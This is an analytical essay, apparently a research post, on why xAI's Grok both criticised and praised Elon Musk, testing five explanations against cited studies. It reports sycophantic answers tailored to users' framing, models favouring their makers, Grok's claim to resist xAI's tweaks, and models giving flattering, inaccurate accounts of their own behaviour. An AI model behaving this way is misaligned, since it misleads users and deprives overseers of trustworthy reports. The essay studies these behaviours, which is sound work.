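Research on open models supports part of this. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three model families and sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. The researchers also gave the models 239 policy statements, in 72 versions each, and compared the answers with the positions in the training data on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. The correlation was 0.88, with a wide 95% interval of about 0.46 to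 0.98 if each issue counts as one observation. Most of the models already showed the correlation before post-training. Only about 6% of the documents in the largest sample leaned either way, so a clear pattern in the answers can coincide with a lean in a small part of the data.

Outsiders can't repeat this for Grok, because xAI gives only broad categories of its training data.

If Grok was repeating its sources, filtering out accusations that Musk spreads misinformation should make it name him less often. The size of the drop would depend on how strongly the model's weights already associate him with misinformation, and removing the filter should reverse it. With no instruction about Musk, Grok's tone on each subject should match the coverage of that subject, and rewording a question about the same subject should matter little. A new model should give much the same answers as the old one,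 since it would be trained on similar text and search the same web.

The praise of November 2025 is harder to explain this way, because few serious publications have probably claimed that Musk is fitter than James. But Grok's sources include Musk's admirers on X as well as his critics in the press. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grokipedia may describe each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor Mike DeWine signed a law restricting abortion, while Grokipedia introduces the same fact with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Grok could similarly imitate Musk's fans when asked about his greatness.

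### Grok played the blunt character xAI asked for

xAI has told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A blunt character who spared the boss would be unconvincing, so Grok's remark about not polishing Musk's shoes may have been the character working as intended. The instructions didn't have to mention Musk. Models learn characters from text, and irreverent people in books and on the internet often mock the powerful.

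Training Grok to be cheeky might also have changed its opinions in ways that xAI couldn't easily predict. Terry (2026) saw a similar effect in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, after training one version of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer Southern teams. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both versions' political beliefs moved well away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and without a clear bias to the left or right.

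If this explanation is right, filtering Grok's sources should remove some of its material without changing its tone, and lifting the filter should restore that material. Without instructions about Musk, Grok should mock him as much as it mocks other powerful people. Playful questions should get harsher answers than requests for figures. The mockery should continue after a change of model only if xAI keeps Grok's character.

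The character accounts for Grok's jokes better than for its choice of Musk. Grok's first answer to Koepnick was sober and full of caveats.

### Grok followed the instruction to seek the truth

Musk says he wants a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and Grok may have contradicted him because it followed that instruction. If the evidence shows that he spreads false claims, a model that follows it will say so, even if that doesn't suit him. This would also explain why Grok sometimes agreed with him, and the truth of Grok's main charge gives the explanation some support.

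A source filter would conflict with a model's instruction to follow the evidence. The model might hedge, or tell the user that it had ignored some sources, and it should return to a plain verdict once xAI removed the filter. With no instruction about Musk, it should follow the evidence whether or not this favours him. It should also give the same verdict on the same facts however users phrase the question. A new model should give that verdict too, provided that xAI keeps the instruction and trains the model to follow it.

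When its sources are accurate, a truth-seeking Grok is hard to distinguish from one that repeats them. The two would differ if many newspapers had repeated a false accusation against Musk and a public document refuted it. A truth-seeking model with access to the document should reject the accusation. None of the viral exchanges is a clean test, but some of Grok's mistakes look more like repetition. In February 2025, for example, it cited outdated articles from 2021 to support its ranking of misinformation spreaders on X.

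### Grok gave people the answers their questions invited

Post-training often rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement. A user who tells Grok not to cover for Musk has shown which answer they want. This explanation can account for both Grok's criticism of Musk and its praise of him, since his critics and admirers would each get the answer they wanted.

The language of a question can affect a model's answer. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) described conflicts between pairs of countries and asked models which side had acted more justifiably. With the same weights and scenarios, Mistral 7B, a French model, was biased against France when asked in English and in its favour when asked in French. The English result is shaky, because the model assigned only about 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers.

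If framing explains Grok's criticism, adding or removing a source filter should have little effect on whether it agrees with an accusation in the user's message. With no instruction about Musk, Grok should criticise him to his critics and praise him to his fans. Rewording the question should change the answer more than anything else, and how critical a new model is should depend on how readily it agrees with people.

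The framing of a question can explain why Grok named somebody, but not why it named Musk. Grok also doesn't always give in to users. In May 2026, it refused to agree with a Musk supporter that Hitler had been a socialist.

### Grok held values that conflict with Musk's

The most dramatic explanation is that Grok contradicted Musk because of its own values. This isn't absurd, since a model can acquire stable leanings that its maker didn't choose. In the strongest version, Grok might care about honest elections or vaccination, which would lead it to criticize many of Musk's posts even if it didn't dislike him.

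In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, including an early Grok, and repeated each test ten times. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre, although the models came from many organisations. Rozado also tested five base models, which had pretraining but no post-training. These scored close to the centre, about where random answers would put them, but 42% of their responses were invalid, so Rozado considered this result inconclusive.

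He then trained GPT-3.5 further on 6.8 million tokens of conservative text, which moved its scores to the right. That is less than a millionth of the text xAI used to pretrain Grok 4.5. If xAI's post-training gave Grok a political slant, on purpose or by accident, it may have done so with little text.

Bladon and Bent found stronger evidence that post-training creates such leanings. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, none of them Grok. Six of the base models had only small preferences between countries. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model's view of China in the direction expected from its maker's country. The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. With so few models, the six-out-of-seven result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.125), though a test that also used the size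 of the shifts was significant (*p* = 0.032).

This seems to contradict the finding of Ceron and colleagues that political positions mostly appear in pretraining. But the two teams tested different models on different subjects, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have biases that their multiple-choice questions don't detect. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) is also inconclusive. It found no significant correlation between an open model's views on US Supreme Court cases and its post-training data, but the two datasets had relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the 32 cases.

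If post-training usually brings a model closer to its maker's outlook, any values in Grok that oppose Musk's are more likely to be left over from pretraining than to come from post-training.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024; published in a journal in January 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues looked for values in how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. Each model then rated how favourable its own descriptions were. Among American models answering in English, xAI's Grok 1.5 and Google's Gemini were at opposite ends of the range. Gemini described people associated with progressive causes more favourably, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

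The two studies are compatible, because Grok could lean left on Rozado's tests and still be to the right of Gemini. Grok 1.5 was probably closer to Musk's politics than Gemini was, yet its successor criticised him to Koepnick, so a progressive outlook peculiar to Grok is an unlikely cause. Despite their paper's title, Buyl and colleagues didn't investigate what caused the differences between models.

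If Grok held values opposed to Musk's, it should criticise him on other grounds when xAI filters its sources, and return to the original criticism when xAI removes the filter. With no instructions about Musk, it should oppose his views on many subjects. It should still criticise him when the question is reworded or comes from an admirer. A new model might not criticise him, because new training can produce new values.

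### The predictions and what happened

| If Grok... | Source filter added | Source filter removed | No instruction mentions Musk | Question reworded | Model replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeated its sources | Less criticism | Criticism returns | Follows the coverage | Similar answer on the same subject | Similar answer |
| played a blunt character | Less material, same tone | More material, same tone | Mocks all powerful people | Harsher when the user is playful | Depends on the character |
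| sought the truth | Hedging or disclosure | Plain verdict returns | Follows the evidence | Same verdict on the same facts | Same verdict, if the instruction stays |
| followed the framing | Loaded questions still work | Little change | Agrees with critics and fans alike | Different answer | Depends on how agreeable the model is |
| had opposing values | Criticism on other grounds | Original criticism returns | Opposes Musk on many subjects | Similar answer | May change |
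| *What happened* | Musk a "notable contender" | Musk named again, with caveats | Criticism in February 2025; searches for his views in July; partiality to xAI in 2026 tests | Musk's rank changed, but not the basic charge | Grok 2 and 3 gave similar reasons; later models both praised and contradicted him |

The filter is the least useful test of these explanations because the few published answers are consistent with all of them. They fit even the framing explanation, since "notable contender" and "one of the most significant spreaders" are not very different.

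The periods when no instruction mentioned Musk are more informative, and they provide the strongest evidence against the idea that Grok held values opposed to his. It would be odd for a model with such values to look up Musk's opinions for guidance. Later training may have removed these values from Grok 2 and Grok 3, but values that are assumed to come and go whenever Grok's behaviour changes explain very little.

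The most plausible explanation for the misinformation answers combines several of the five. On this account, Grok got Musk's name from its sources, which fits well with the similar reasons Grok 2 and Grok 3 gave. Whether it had to pick one person depended on the question, and the jokes came from its character. The instruction to seek the truth may also have helped, but its effect is hard to distinguish from Grok repeating its sources, because the reporting on Musk's posts was largely accurate.

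None of this fully explains the praise, because framing can explain the sillier comparisons but not the answer about the greatest person in modern history.

### Why a reversible behaviour can have a deep source

A strong enough instruction can suppress a behaviour wherever it comes from, so a behaviour isn't necessarily superficial just because one line in the prompt can stop it. Suppose someone thinks Grok's naming of Musk is equally likely to come from the search results or from the weights, and an order not to name him works 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second (both figures are invented). Seeing the order work should then lower the estimated probability that the weights are responsible only from 50% to about 49%.

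In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) studied a behaviour that was easy to reverse but came from the weights. They gave models lists of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and asked them to put one of two names after each word. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o paired good words with GPT and bad words with Gemini 98% of the time. Through the API, without the website's instructions, the figure was 53%, close to chance.

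The researchers then added one line to the system prompt. The figure rose to 94% when the line identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when it identified the model as Gemini. The line determined which name the model favoured, but it didn't include an instruction to favour that name. The model's tendency to favour its own name came from the weights, and it stayed the same when the preference reversed.

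Grok named Musk again after xAI removed the source filter from its system prompt, so something other than that line must have produced the answer. The answer's return is better evidence of its cause than its suppression was.

The return of Grok's criticism still doesn't show that Grok held a value. If a search engine stopped blocking articles critical of Musk, they would reappear in its results, but that wouldn't mean the search engine disapproved of him.

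The tests of partiality also complicate the view that the unfiltered answer is the "real" Grok. Finke and Casper probably used no system prompt, and the Grok models they tested were lenient towards xAI. If removing instructions reveals what a model is really like, this leniency is at least as real as the criticism of Musk.

### What "built by xAI" may do to Grok's answers

The models that Lehr and colleagues tested, which did not include Grok, also favoured their own companies and chief executives. If Grok has the same tendency, the line in its prompt naming xAI as its maker should make it more favourable to Musk, yet it still criticised him. The same tendency might also make the public chatbot favour xAI even more than the models in Finke and Casper's study did, since those models probably had no such line.

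This research offers only indirect support for Willison's guess that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views because it could identify who had built it. Putting a name next to a pleasant word is very different from adopting a chief executive's opinion on Gaza, but in both cases a short statement of identity could affect answers to questions the statement didn't mention.

The experiments also give some reason to doubt that telling a model to seek the truth can make it impartial. Lehr and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to be neutral and unbiased, but its preference for its assigned name didn't change. They saw this as evidence that the model wasn't just playing a role. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could treat "You are Gemini" as a role and give little weight to a general request for neutrality.

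### Grok's statements about its own motives

In March 2025, Grok generated replies to users stating that it stuck to the evidence despite xAI's attempts to tweak its answers. These replies are weak evidence for the truth-seeking explanation, because models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, then asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The models seemed to have a rough idea of how AI systems behave, but to know little about how they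 differed from other models.

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. The models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviours to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

Explaining a particular answer is different from predicting a habit, so Grok could have been right about why it named Musk. But its explanation was generic and flattering, as one would expect from a model without special insight into itself. An AI that tells the truth under corporate pressure is a familiar character, and Grok could have described itself that way regardless of what produced the answer.

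In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average behaviour of the other models (a correlation of 0.53), which can be measured without asking the model anything. This suggests testing why Grok named Musk by putting Koepnick's question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many times, with search turned on. If they name Musk about as often as Grok does, shared sources are probably the main reason, and there is little need to appeal to Grok's character or values. If Grok names him much more often, the cause is probably something particular to Grok, such as its prompt, its training or the posts it finds on X.
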